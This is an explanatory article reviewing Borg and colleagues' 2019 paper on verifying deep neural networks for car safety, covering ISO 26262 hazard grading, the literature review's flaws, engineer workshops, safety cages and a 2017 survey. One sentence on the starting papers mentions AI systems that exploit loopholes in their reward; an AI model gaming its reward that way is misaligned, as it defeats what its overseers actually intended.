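# "Safely Entering the Deep": Markus Borg and colleagues' 2019 review of verification and validation for machine learning in cars

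## The paper, the project behind it and the safety standard it examined

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), by Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and colleagues, is a research article about how to show that a car is safe when part of its software is a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights learned from data and arranged in layers. It reviews verification and validation for machine learning and reports on a "challenge elicitation", in which the researchers asked engineers in the vehicle industry what they were struggling with. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. A braking system can pass verification but fail validation if its specification left something out.

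The *Journal of Automotive Software Engineering* received the manuscript on 28 May 2018, accepted it on 13 December and published it online on 31 January 2019 as the first article of its first issue. Of the ten authors, three worked at RISE, Sweden's state-owned group of research institutes, three at Blekinge Institute of Technology, two at the engineering firm QRTECH and two at the truck maker AB Volvo. Borg, the first author, was then at RISE and is now a principal researcher at the software company CodeScene and an adjunct lecturer at Lund University. According to his Researchr page, his work on quality assurance for systems with machine-learning components includes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator.

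The paper came out of SMILE, a research programme that Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, funded through a scheme called FFI. The Swedish government and the vehicle industry jointly put about €100 million a year into FFI research, according to the first SMILE project's final report, *SMILE* (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017). That report calls the project a pre-study, and Vinnova's *SMILE Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* lists its grant as 500,000 Swedish kronor for November 2016 to September 2017. A second grant, which the paper also acknowledges, was about nine times as large. Vinnova's *SMILE II* lists it as 4,694,885 kronor for October 2017 to September 2019. Borg and colleagues finished collecting survey answers in August 2017, under the first grant, so the answers were well over a year old when the paper appeared.

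The paper lists five partners: RISE, AB Volvo, Volvo Cars (a separate company that makes passenger cars), QRTECH and the engineering consultancy Semcon. The 2017 report lists the first four as participants and mentions Semcon only in connection with a neighbouring project, so Semcon probably joined later. Semcon was a partner in the third SMILE project. In *Public Report SMILE III*, Borg, Bui and colleagues summarise that project as a move from concepts towards a reference design and prototypes.

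### Learned software and written software

A car that steers itself, or helps its driver to brake or keep in lane, needs perception: software that works out from sensor data where the other vehicles, people, animals and lane markings are. Front-facing cameras are the most common source of that data. The difficulty is that nobody knows how to write down rules that reliably pick an animal out of a grid of pixels. Before deep learning, engineers got part of the way by hand. They chose properties of the image that seemed useful, such as colours, edges, shapes and textures, wrote code to extract them, and let a simpler learning program work from the result. A deep neural network learns such features directly from the images. Borg and colleagues credit convolutional networks, the type that dominated image recognition at the time, with matching human accuracy at classifying images after only five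 years of steady improvement from 2010. (That was a result about sorting pictures into categories, which is some way short of driving.)

In rough outline, training starts with people labeling a large set of images, for example as "animal" or "no animal". The network computes an answer for each image, and a training algorithm compares the answer with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network in the car. Some systems keep learning after installation, but the paper deals mostly with frozen ones.

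An engineer writing a braking rule for a radar might divide the distance to the obstacle by the closing speed and have the car brake if the result is below some number of seconds. A colleague can read that line of code and question the number. A tester can run the program on both sides of the threshold, and an assessor can trace the line back to its requirement. An animal detector has no such line. It may hold hundreds of millions of weights, none of which stands for "animal" by itself. If the detector misses deer at dusk, the engineers cannot correct a deer rule. They have to add images or alter the network's structure and train it again, which may also change its answers on images it used to handle correctly. Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, called this way of building programs "Software 2.0". Borg and his colleagues assumed that such networks would sometimes fail in situations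 unlike those in their training data, and that engineers could not work out when.

They fixed three terms at the outset, each borrowed from an existing source:

- Safety, from the general standard IEC 61508, is freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or of damage to people's health.
- Robustness, from a 1990 glossary of the engineering body IEEE, is the degree to which a component can function correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment is stressful.
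- Reliability, from an engineering textbook, is the probability that a component does what it should for a desired period without failure, in specified environments and with a desired confidence.

In practice, a system can have one of these properties without the others. A detector that performs well for years in the daylight its makers specified is reliable by this definition, but it is not robust if low sun blinds it. The car's safety also depends on what the rest of the car does when the detector goes wrong. Safety here means freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

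### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

For electronics in road vehicles, the industry's main answer to that question is ISO 26262, a standard for functional safety. It deals with the harm that follows when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, such as power steering that cuts out in a bend or an airbag that fires on a smooth road. It is based on IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics that several industries have adapted. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety agency, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) described ISO 26262 as voluntary and as the first comprehensive standard of its kind for cars.

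Borg and colleagues worked from the first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles*, published in November 2011. The standard applies to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, and its ten parts cover a system from concept through development and production to decommissioning. Development follows a V shape. Engineers work down one arm from the requirements on the whole system to the individual software units, then up the other arm, testing the units, then their combinations and finally the whole system. The edition explicitly excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. That exclusion is awkward for a camera system that runs exactly as built and still fails to recognise an animal. A later standard addressed such cases.

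Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers define the system, list the ways its malfunctions could endanger people, and pair each hazard with a driving situation. They then rate each pair, which the standard calls a hazardous event, on three scales.

| Scale | What the engineers estimate | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal) |
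| Exposure | How likely the vehicle is to be in that driving situation | E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability) |
| Controllability | How easily the driver or someone else could avert the harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

Exposure is the easiest of these to misread. It is the likelihood that the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the electronics fail. The analysis assumes that the malfunction has happened. The grade will determine how much effort goes into preventing the malfunction, so it would be circular to assume in advance that malfunctions are rare. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) give rough percentages for controllability in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*. They put an event in C2 if 90 to 99 per cent of drivers could avert the harm and in C3 if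 fewer than 90 per cent could.

The three classes together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). ISO publishes the levels as a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that the company's normal quality process is enough. Events with a zero on any scale need no ASIL. Of the 36 remaining combinations, half are QM and only one, S3 with E4 and C3, is D.

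Suppose an automatic emergency brake uses a camera to spot large animals, and it fails to brake when one is on the road. On a fast country road at dusk, the collision could kill the people in the car, which suggests the highest severity class. In a car park at walking pace, it would barely dent the bumper. Exposure depends on how the team describes the situation. Driving on a country road at dusk is common for many Swedish drivers, but doing so with an elk 40 metres ahead is rare for everyone. Controllability depends on what the driver is doing. If the brake is only a backup for somebody who is watching the road, many drivers will brake for themselves. If the car is driving itself and the person behind the wheel is reading, hardly anyone will react in time. With the other two classes unchanged, moving from C2 to C3 raises an event from, say, ASIL A to ASIL B.

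The same team would also have to grade the opposite malfunction, braking hard for an animal that is not there. The danger then comes from the car behind, so controllability depends largely on that car's driver. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce the risk of missing a real animal but increase the risk of braking for no reason.

There is no official rating for either event, so the final letter depends a good deal on judgement, and two competent teams could rate the same event differently. Becker and colleagues had this problem with buses. Crossing railway tracks is unusual for vehicles in general, but a bus whose route includes a level crossing does it many times a day, and they found no guidance in the standard on which figure to use. They also found that a trained bus driver improved the controllability rating enough to offset the greater danger to pedestrians, but warned that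 this might no longer be true once automation removed the driver. Van Eikema Hommes had already concluded that exposure and controllability ratings needed better data from purpose-built experiments, and that the process standards lacked a precise definition of "unreasonable risk".

Once the team has graded an event, it writes a safety goal for it, such as "the car shall brake for large animals in its path", and assigns it that grade, the ASIL. The requirements that engineers derive from the goal normally inherit the grade, all the way down to the software that interprets the camera image. However, engineers may develop a part to a lower grade than the goal's if they split a requirement between redundant parts that are sufficiently independent of each other, which the standard calls decomposition.

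The ASIL then determines how the engineers must work. The standard contains tables of methods, which ISO marks as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL. The software methods include inspecting the code and measuring how much of its structure the tests have exercised, and these fit neural networks badly. ISO lets a company use an unlisted method, or even depart from a requirement, if it gives a rationale, though for a departure the rationale must also be assessed. Finally, the developer assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

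The second edition of ISO 26262 came out in December 2018, the same month the journal accepted the paper. Borg and his colleagues had expected it to cover trucks, buses and motorcycles as well as cars, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) does apply to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. ISO's list of main changes also includes guidance on semiconductors and fault tolerance and references to cybersecurity, but not machine learning. Nominal performance stayed out of scope.

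### Two questions and four kinds of evidence

Borg and colleagues asked what the state of the art was in verifying and validating safety-critical systems that rely on machine learning, and what the main challenges were in engineering such systems for cars when some components are deep neural networks. The first question was much broader. Research on neural networks in safety-critical car systems was still young, so they also included other kinds of machine learning and other machines, such as aircraft and robots.

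Borg and his colleagues gathered evidence in two ways, each combining published research with the views of people in industry. In the first, project members searched informally for related work and discussed what they found at six workshops with experts from the partner companies. In the second, researchers carried out a snowballing review, which starts from a few papers and follows both their references and the later papers that cite them. They sorted the findings into categories of challenges and proposed solutions, then asked practitioners, including people outside the project, about those categories in an online questionnaire.

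Borg and colleagues split the work this way because of a trade-off between relevance and rigour that they say "plagues" applied research. A study that follows a strict, repeatable procedure can answer questions that no engineer is asking, while one that follows engineers' own concerns can be impossible to repeat. The informal search and the workshops favoured relevance. The researchers were certain that these findings mattered to the Swedish car industry, but admitted that the work was ad hoc and hard to trace or replicate. The snowballing review and the survey favoured rigour. The review followed a published procedure, but the survey was less rigorous because it used a convenience sample, meaning whoever the researchers could readily reach.

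The two tracks were slightly less independent than the authors say. Fourteen papers from the informal search were the starting point for the snowballing. The researchers presented interim results of the review at the fourth workshop and the final results at the sixth, and they sent survey invitations to the project's wider network as well as to LinkedIn groups. Agreement between the tracks is therefore some evidence for a finding, but weaker evidence than if two unconnected teams had reached the same answer.

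## The literature review and how later researchers used it

Borg and colleagues chose snowballing because researchers in a young field do not yet share a vocabulary. A keyword search for "neural network" could easily miss a paper from 2000 called *Certifying Adaptive Flight Control Software*, which the snowballing did find. The researchers included only papers that described the engineering of an autonomous machine based on machine learning and dealt with verification, validation or safety analysis. They excluded papers that dealt instead with other engineering concerns, such as requirements engineering, software architecture and implementation.

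### Fourteen starting papers and four rounds

Borg and colleagues found 14 starting papers through exploratory searches in Google Scholar and picked them for variety. One was about a deep neural network that spots small obstacles on the road, a task close to that of the animal detector workshop participants discussed. Another described an autonomous vehicle's test drive from Italy to China. Two were about AI safety in general. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei and colleagues set out five research problems, including systems that exploit loopholes in their reward and systems that fail when conditions differ from their training. The other was a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, on design principles for keeping AI systems in line with their operators' interests. Borg and colleagues included it for its "more philosophical perspective on safety".

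In each of four rounds of snowballing, two researchers collected candidates and two others checked them against the criteria. The rounds added 13, 18, 13 and 7 entries, the newest from 2017. The researchers reported a total of 64 papers.

The printed list does not add up to 64. The label P58 appears twice, which makes 65 entries, but four references have two labels each, which leaves 61 different works. These look like citation errors rather than double counting. For example, one label credits a 2002 paper to "J. Schumann and S. Nelson" and another credits the same paper to "J. Schumann et al.", so Borg and colleagues probably meant the second label for a different work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, whose first author is a J. Taylor, appears again in the third round among papers on flight control. A work by Brian Taylor, who edited a NASA-funded book on that subject,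 would fit better there. The same errors appear in the preprint that Borg and colleagues posted in December 2018, so the journal's typesetters did not cause them. The true total may well be 64, but nobody can rebuild the set from the printed list, although this part of the study was meant to be repeatable.

### What the papers worried about and what they proposed

The team first tried to sort the challenges by the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the solutions by four general safety strategies that Kush Varshney had applied to machine learning. Neither scheme covered what the papers contained, so the researchers built their own categories from the papers. The counts below are of distinct challenges or proposals. A paper can contribute more than one, and one that appears in several papers is counted once.

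| Category | What it covers | Count | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenges** | | | |
| State-space explosion | The very large number of possible inputs | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness | Invalid inputs or stressful conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Requirements specification | Stating what the system should learn to do | 3 | 2 |
| Test specification | Designing tests, for example when outputs vary between runs | 3 | 3 |
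| Systems engineering | Combining learned and conventional components | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | The difficulty of seeing inside the learned component | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs that somebody has designed to fool the system | 1 | 1 |
| **Solutions** | | | |
| Formal methods | Mathematical proof that a specification holds | 8 | 8 |
| Control theory | Checking learning behaviour with the theory of automatic control | 7 | 8 |
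| Probabilistic methods | Statistics, such as Bayesian analysis and confidence intervals | 7 | 9 |
| Test case design | Ways to generate effective tests | 5 | 5 |
| Process guidelines | Advice on working practices, such as collecting training data | 4 | 4 |

The challenge counts come from just eight papers, three of which were starting papers, and one NASA report from 2004 contributes to five of the seven categories. State-space explosion leads robustness by six to four, so moving one or two items would change the order. At least one item arguably belongs elsewhere. A US Air Force report in the starting set lists "state-space explosion" as the first of its four problems, but the results table does not include the report under that challenge. Borg and colleagues also observed that discussion of state-space explosion was mostly recent and suggested that the spread of deep networks might explain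 this, but two of the four papers they cite for it date from 2005 and 2007.

"Safely Entering the Deep" is also inconsistent about which challenges concerned academics most. In the results, the challenges that papers mention most often are state-space explosion and robustness. The summary table instead lists state-space explosion and transparency, and contrasts these with industry's concern for robustness. The table has some basis, because the proposed solutions addressed transparency more often than any other challenge. But the discussion also says that academic publications had "highlighted" transparency more than robustness, although only two papers described transparency as a challenge and four described robustness as one. If robustness was the academics' second most common concern, their views were closer to the engineers' than the summary table suggests.

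Some of the solutions seem to be in the wrong category. A paper whose title ends "using a Bayesian approach" is under formal methods, although Borg and colleagues include Bayesian analysis in their definition of probabilistic methods. The next paper on the list, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, is under probabilistic methods, so the two may have been swapped. A paper on recognising road signs in real time is under process guidelines. A few corrections like these might change the exact ranking, but the broad finding that researchers had proposed more mathematical and statistical methods than ways of designing tests would still hold.

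### Lessons from neural flight controllers

Borg and colleagues found two peaks in the publication dates of the papers they reviewed. The first was 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, most of them about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, which adjust how they steer an aircraft in flight. NASA researchers, for example, flight-tested a modified F-15 whose controller adapted to a simulated failure of a tail surface. The second peak was 25 papers from 2013 to 2016, which Borg and colleagues describe as mostly automotive. They concluded that carmakers could learn from what aerospace engineers had done about a decade earlier, under safety standards that resembled ISO 26262 in several respects.

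The peaks partly result from how the search began. The researchers chose one starting paper, a 2003 sample of research for NASA, "to snowball research conducted in the beginning of the millennium". Johann Schumann was an author of ten of the 27 different works in the first peak, and papers by people who work together tend to cite one another. About half of the 25 works in the second peak are papers that the researchers had picked themselves, since 12 of the 14 starting papers fall in those years, counting one by the date of its preprint. Judging by their titles, only about ten of the 25 are about road vehicles, though that is more than for any other kind of machine.

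Borg and colleagues knew about this kind of problem. In the method section, they call the choice of starting papers "a major threat" to any snowballing review and warn that following citations can miss work outside a "research clique". They also say at the start of the discussion that it will end with the main threats to validity, but the article goes straight to its conclusion. The peaks are therefore poor evidence of how much research each industry did. A useful body of aerospace work did exist, though, and the advice to carmakers depends only on that.

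Much of that work is in a 2006 book that Brian Taylor edited for a project sponsored by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, Taylor concluded that five parts of normal engineering practice had to change for neural networks:

- *Configuration management*, which keeps track of versions, has to cover the training data, the network's structure and the learning algorithm as well as the code. If an animal detector starts missing deer after an update, engineers need to know which images went into each version.
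- *Requirements* have to state what knowledge the network should acquire and how it should acquire and act on it.
- *Design documents* have to record choices such as the network's structure and the training data, so that somebody can check whether they were appropriate.
- *Development* runs in many short cycles until the network reaches some numerical target, so checking has to happen throughout and not only at the end.
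- *Testing* has to establish both that the network has learned what the requirements asked for and that its structure learns better than the alternatives.

A later NASA report, from 2015, reviewed the obstacles to certifying adaptive systems. The hardest, according to the report, was writing requirements that completely describe the systems' behaviour. It also cited poor documentation in open-source AI software and a gap in expertise between engineers and regulators.

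Some of these lessons apply to cars better than others. Many of the flight controllers kept learning in flight, and several of the papers use control theory to show that the learning would stay stable. A camera network with frozen weights does not have that problem, but its range of possible inputs is far larger, since an image contains many more numbers than a set of readings from flight instruments. Taylor's advice about working practices should transfer more easily than the stability proofs, because any team that trains a network has to keep track of its data. Borg and colleagues offered the transfer of knowledge as a hypothesis.

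Borg's team considered a 2014 US Air Force report by Matthew Clark and colleagues the study closest to their own. The year-long study drew on three workshops, one each with industry, academia and government agencies. The report named four "enduring problems" in certifying autonomous systems. One is state-space explosion, which gets worse if a system keeps learning and may respond differently to the same input over time. Another is unpredictable environments, where the system must respond to events that nobody programmed it for. The other two are emergent behaviour, meaning unintended consequences of the way an adaptive system acts, and communication between people and machines, including the handover of control between them.

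Clark and colleagues wanted researchers to pursue remedies including checks that restrain a system while it is running and better ways of combining different pieces of evidence into one safety case. Borg and colleagues treat the agreement between the problems in the Air Force report and their own findings as corroboration, but it is weak corroboration because the report was one of their starting papers and contributed to three of their categories.

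### Was there really a gap?

None of the solutions in the review addressed challenges in requirements specification or systems engineering, which Borg and colleagues took to indicate a research gap. This is probably the review's most useful finding, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers had deliberately excluded papers on requirements engineering and software architecture unless they also dealt with verification, validation or safety. The excluded papers are where one would expect to find such solutions. Taylor's book, which the researchers already had, also gives advice on writing requirements for a neural network.

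Later reviews give the finding some support, though. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, searched seven databases for work from January 2015 to September 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They began with 13,464 results and ended with 217 papers, only four of which they found by snowballing. Two reviewers scored each paper against a list of quality questions, and the team published its data. More than half of the 217 papers were from 2019 and 2020, after Borg and colleagues had finished their search, so the 2019 article reviews the field just before it grew quickly.

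Tambon and colleagues sorted the papers into robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error without dangerous trials) and direct certification. The 14 papers in the last category tried to describe a whole certification process. Most of the others addressed a single technical problem in a general setting. The reviewers wrote that precise requirements were still missing for steps such as collecting data and training a model, and they found almost no detailed case studies of certification. Only about a fifth of the datasets in the experiments were related to aviation or cars. Many researchers used small pictures of handwritten digits, which are easy to work with but a poor guide to whether a car will detect an animal on the road.

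The uncertainty category also covers detecting inputs unlike the training data, which Borg and colleagues had recommended as part of a safety monitor. According to Tambon and colleagues, researchers usually tested such detectors by checking whether they could tell the training dataset from a completely different one. They noted that this test helps compare detectors but cannot guarantee safety on the road, because the second dataset may not represent all the strange inputs a car could meet. Engineers would need to know how often the detector fails to raise an alarm when the network is about to make an unsafe prediction, and nobody had yet found a way to guarantee that rate.

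The systems-engineering side of the gap also appears in research on testing. In 2020, researchers mapped 70 papers on testing systems with learned components and found only one that focused on how those components work with the rest of the system. Most were about testing a model by itself. This leaves out how the rest of the car responds to a single wrong steering prediction, which may be harmless if the car compensates for it or may set off a series of errors that ends in a crash.

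By 2026 there were enough papers for reviewers to specialise. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked only at how engineers find and repair the cause of a failed test. They discuss at least eleven earlier surveys of testing and related methods, which they found had paid little attention to debugging. The difficulties they describe are largely in systems engineering. A self-driving system typically has separate modules for perception, localisation, planning and control, and each may run hundreds or thousands of times in one test scenario. Every output affects what the sensors pick up next, so a crash can happen many steps after the mistake that caused it. Shaw and colleagues describe the available methods as fragmented but promising. One method is to alter the neurons responsible for an error instead of retraining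 the whole network.

### How other papers cite it

The 2020 mapping of testing research cites Borg and colleagues as a precedent for including preprints in a literature search, and in its discussion of related work as an article with a different scope. It doesn't cite them for any result. The researchers describe Borg and colleagues' article as being about the automotive industry and say that practitioners from that industry validated the findings. However, much of the literature Borg and colleagues reviewed was about aircraft, and fewer than half of their survey respondents worked mainly on cars.

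Researchers on automotive perception were still citing the review in 2025 and 2026. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), which is about managing requirements for data annotation (labelling images and other sensor data for training), cites it, as does *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026). Data leakage happens when information from the test data gets into the training data, so that a network looks better in tests than it really is. The citations alone don't show that researchers relied on the review's findings. Both papers are about the data used to develop perception systems, and the one on annotation also cites an interview study of requirements engineering for automotive perception. By then, people were working on at least one of the two areas where the 2019 review had found no solutions.

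## What engineers said in the workshops and the survey

The workshops were roughly monthly meetings between the researchers and engineers from the partner companies. Borg and colleagues count six workshops, while the project's final report by Englund and colleagues gives six in its summary and five in its description of the method. Borg and colleagues do not report how many people came, but about 30 attended a joint session with ESPLANADE, a 13-partner project that was developing a common safety method for autonomous vehicles. The discussions covered how to make a network robust, how to combine it with conventional software, and how to verify and validate it.

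### The animal detector

Robustness came up in most discussions, but participants rarely used the word in its IEEE sense and usually meant "something you can trust". To give everyone a shared reference, the researchers introduced a simple example, a camera system that either signals an animal or does not. Each image then has one of four outcomes, which engineers record in a table called a confusion matrix. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the workshops. They assume 10,000 images, 100 of which contain an animal, and a detector that finds 95 per cent of the animals and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other images.

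| | Detector signals an animal | Detector gives no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Animal present (100 images) | 95 correct detections | 5 misses |
| No animal (9,900 images) | 99 false alarms | 9,801 correct rejections |

More than half of the alarms are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1 per cent, because images without animals are so much more common. The detector is right on 98.96 per cent of all images, which sounds good until one notices that a detector that never signals anything would be right on 99 per cent. On the road it would also be unbearable. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. (A real system would probably wait for several images to agree before braking.)

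The participants wanted both kinds of error to stay rare at dusk, in rain, in sun glare and when the camera occasionally delivered a poor image. They agreed that this required carefully chosen training data. The data had to match the intended use in the camera's position, orientation and aperture, and in the country and even the city. Because the project included makers of both cars and trucks, somebody asked whether images from a car's camera would be suitable for a truck. A truck's camera sits much higher, so a deer that a car's camera sees against the sky may appear against the road surface. Reusing the car's images would save money, but a truck maker that collected its own could benefit from the better view. Borg and colleagues leave the question open.

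Synthetic images were another way to save money. One suggestion was to train the network first on images from a driving simulator, then on a public collection of street scenes, and finally on images from the region where the vehicle would operate, but nobody knew the best mix. The participants also wanted a way to measure how well a set of training data matched the planned environment, which would have helped with the truck question too.

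### Where ISO 26262 did not fit

Borg and colleagues single out two requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. One, clause 8.4.5, is about verifying the design and code of each software unit. Its list of methods begins with walk-throughs and inspections, in which people read through the work. An engineer can easily read a network's code, which is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, but cannot understand its weights by reading them.

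Clause 9.4.5 is about structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that the tests have exercised. This is a useful check for a written braking rule with two branches, brake and do not brake, because a tester who has tried only one will see that half the branches are untested. But a typical image network has hardly any branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, so a single photograph of an empty road executes nearly all of its code, and coverage could be close to 100 per cent before anyone has tested the detector on an image of an animal.

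The workshops left four questions about the standard open:

- Is a network a software unit, which is the smallest piece that engineers test by itself, or a larger component?
- Can engineers treat a misclassification as a hardware failure, and if so, do the standard's targets for hardware failures apply?
- What is sufficient test coverage for a network?
- Which metrics should specify a network's accuracy, and should targets for them go into the requirements and then into verification?

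The hardware question arises because ISO 26262 treats hardware and software failures differently. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that the standard tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them. Software errors on known inputs can be eliminated, so each failed test is serious and somebody has to assess it. A network that misses five animals in a hundred would never pass under the software rules, so the hardware rules may seem more suitable. But the analogy is poor, because a worn-out chip fails at an unpredictable moment, whereas a frozen network will normally make the same mistake every time it gets the same image, and one foggy morning could produce hundreds of related mistakes in a row.

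The participants seem to have read the standard's coverage requirement too strictly. Borg and colleagues write that the standard "mandates complete test coverage". The clause, as Salay and Czarnecki quote it, requires developers to measure coverage and, if they consider it insufficient, either to add tests or to give a rationale. A developer could therefore argue for something other than covering 100 per cent of the code, but nobody knew what would make that argument convincing for a neural network. Researchers had begun to propose substitutes such as neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that at least one test input has activated.

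By the time of the article, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada had already examined the standard much more systematically. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found five areas where machine learning caused problems:

- *Hazards* can arise without any malfunction, for example when drivers trust the automation too much and stop watching the road.
- *Faults* can lie in the training data or the network's structure, where conventional tools will not find them.
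- *Training sets* take the place of a complete specification, which the standard's V-shaped process needs.
- *End-to-end networks*, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, do away with the separate components that the standard relies on.
- *Software techniques* in the standard often apply only to code that people have written.

For the last of these, Salay and colleagues went through the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software units. About 40 per cent, such as the rule against using one variable name for several things, did not apply to machine learning. Others, such as tests at the boundaries between input ranges, worked unchanged. A third group needed adapting. For instance, engineers cannot walk through a network line by line, but they might be able to do something similar with a tool that explains its outputs.

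Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report covered every requirement in Part 6 and separated two causes of the problem. If engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the model, 97 per cent of the standard's testing methods remain usable, but only 26 per cent of its verification methods do. These figures give highly recommended methods double weight. If engineers can interpret the model but have no specification, about half of each kind remain usable. An animal detector has both problems, and the report gives no figure for that combination.

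Salay and colleagues thought ISO could adapt the standard by defining techniques by their purpose, for example by asking for any accepted way of making software clearer, and by accepting partial specifications where complete ones were impossible. A partial specification such as "a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall" does not define a pedestrian, but it rules out some false alarms. Borg and colleagues cited this analysis as evidence of a gap between machine learning and the standard, but they did not believe in "quick fixes" and thought closing the gap would probably take new standards.

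Borg and colleagues say in their abstract that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs", but they offer no clause-by-clause analysis of their own to support this. The claim is hard to reconcile with Salay's finding that more than half of the unit-level techniques applied directly or after adaptation. Counting techniques can understate the problem, though, because most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly were for the lower ASILs, and the lack of a complete specification affects the whole process. Together, the two papers make a good case that the standard needed substantial additions, but neither shows that these had to go into a separate document.

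### A cage around the network

If engineers cannot show that a network will always be right, they can try to build the rest of the car so that a wrong answer does no harm. The researchers "repeatedly reminded" participants to think about the whole system, and the idea that got most attention was the safety cage. For the animal detector, it would work like this:

1. A separate monitor receives the same camera images as the network.
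2. The monitor performs novelty detection, which means estimating whether an image resembles the data that the engineers used for training. A deer at dusk should pass if the training set contained many such images. A view through a lens half covered in snow probably should not.
3. If the image is too unfamiliar, the car stops relying on the network and switches to a "safe track".
4. The safe track contains no machine learning, so engineers can develop and check it by conventional methods.

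The safe track has to do something cruder than detect animals, because nobody knows how to write an animal detector by hand. Heckemann and colleagues, who proposed safety cages for cars in 2011, suggested an emergency stop or a reduced level of function. In Salay and Czarnecki's more precise example, a written rule treats any object less than eight feet tall as a pedestrian when the network has low confidence. An assessor can read that rule, though it would also make the car slow down for many harmless objects, such as dustbins.

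Heckemann argued for the cage using decomposition, which splits a safety requirement between independent parts. If the cage can keep the car safe whatever the network does, the cage can carry the high ASIL, and the company can develop the network under its normal quality process. The strict methods then apply only to the cage, which is small and simple enough for them to be practical. Englund and colleagues hoped that engineers might even be able to prove the cage correct mathematically. They also expected the images that triggered the monitor to show what was missing from the training data.

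This depends on the monitor being simple, but judging whether a camera image is unfamiliar is not simple. Borg and colleagues say they chose the cage partly because deep-network technology was "ready to provide what is needed in terms of novelty detection". But if the monitor is itself a neural network, nobody can inspect the part with the high ASIL, and Heckemann's argument no longer works. The monitor can also miss dangerous cases, because a network sometimes misreads an ordinary image. Kush Varshney and colleagues had pointed out that a classifier needs to reject an input in two situations: when it falls close to the boundary between two categories, and when there were too few similar training examples. Novelty detection deals mainly with the second situation.

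### The survey of summer 2017

The questionnaire was open from 1 July to 31 August 2017, and 49 people answered it. Twenty worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace, and most of the others were in railways, process industries, government or the military. Thirty-eight worked in Europe. None of the 49 claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Sixteen could build something with it, alone or with guidance, 25 had a basic awareness of it, and eight knew nothing about it.

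Twenty-nine respondents agreed that using machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisations, and the same number said that their organisations considered such applications particularly difficult to verify and validate. Only ten thought that their organisation was well prepared. The respondents then rated how important seven challenges were and how promising five kinds of solution were. The results below are from the preprint by Borg and colleagues, where 5 means "extremely", 4 "moderately" and 3 "somewhat". Answers of "I don't know" are counted as missing.

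| Item | Median | Most common answer | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenges** | | | |
| Robustness | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| State-space explosion | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Transparency | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Systems engineering | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Requirements specification | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Test specification | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Adversarial attacks | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| **Solutions** | | | |
| Simulated test cases | 4 | 5 | 8 |
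| Formal methods | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Control theory | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Process guidelines | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Probabilistic methods | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Robustness had a clear lead in the survey, with 29 of the 42 people who rated it (69 per cent) calling it extremely important. It is less clear what they meant by the word. Workshop participants had used it loosely, to mean that a safety system should be something you can trust. If survey respondents did the same, it is surprising that 13 of them rated it any lower. Borg and colleagues recognised this problem and called for a study of what the industry means by robustness.

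Simulated test cases have a smaller lead. Of the 41 people who rated them, 18 called them extremely promising and 12 moderately promising. The median rating was "moderately promising", the second-highest of five possible answers, and it was the same for formal methods, control theory and process guidelines. Borg and colleagues nonetheless contrast the industry's enthusiasm for simulation with its view of the mathematical and statistical approaches as "only moderately promising".

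The survey also replaced the literature review's broad category of "test case design" with "simulated test cases". The two overlap, since some of the reviewed papers used simulation, but an engineer who likes testing in a simulator does not necessarily endorse using genetic algorithms to choose the tests. This change in wording weakens the article's claim that academics and industry preferred different solutions.

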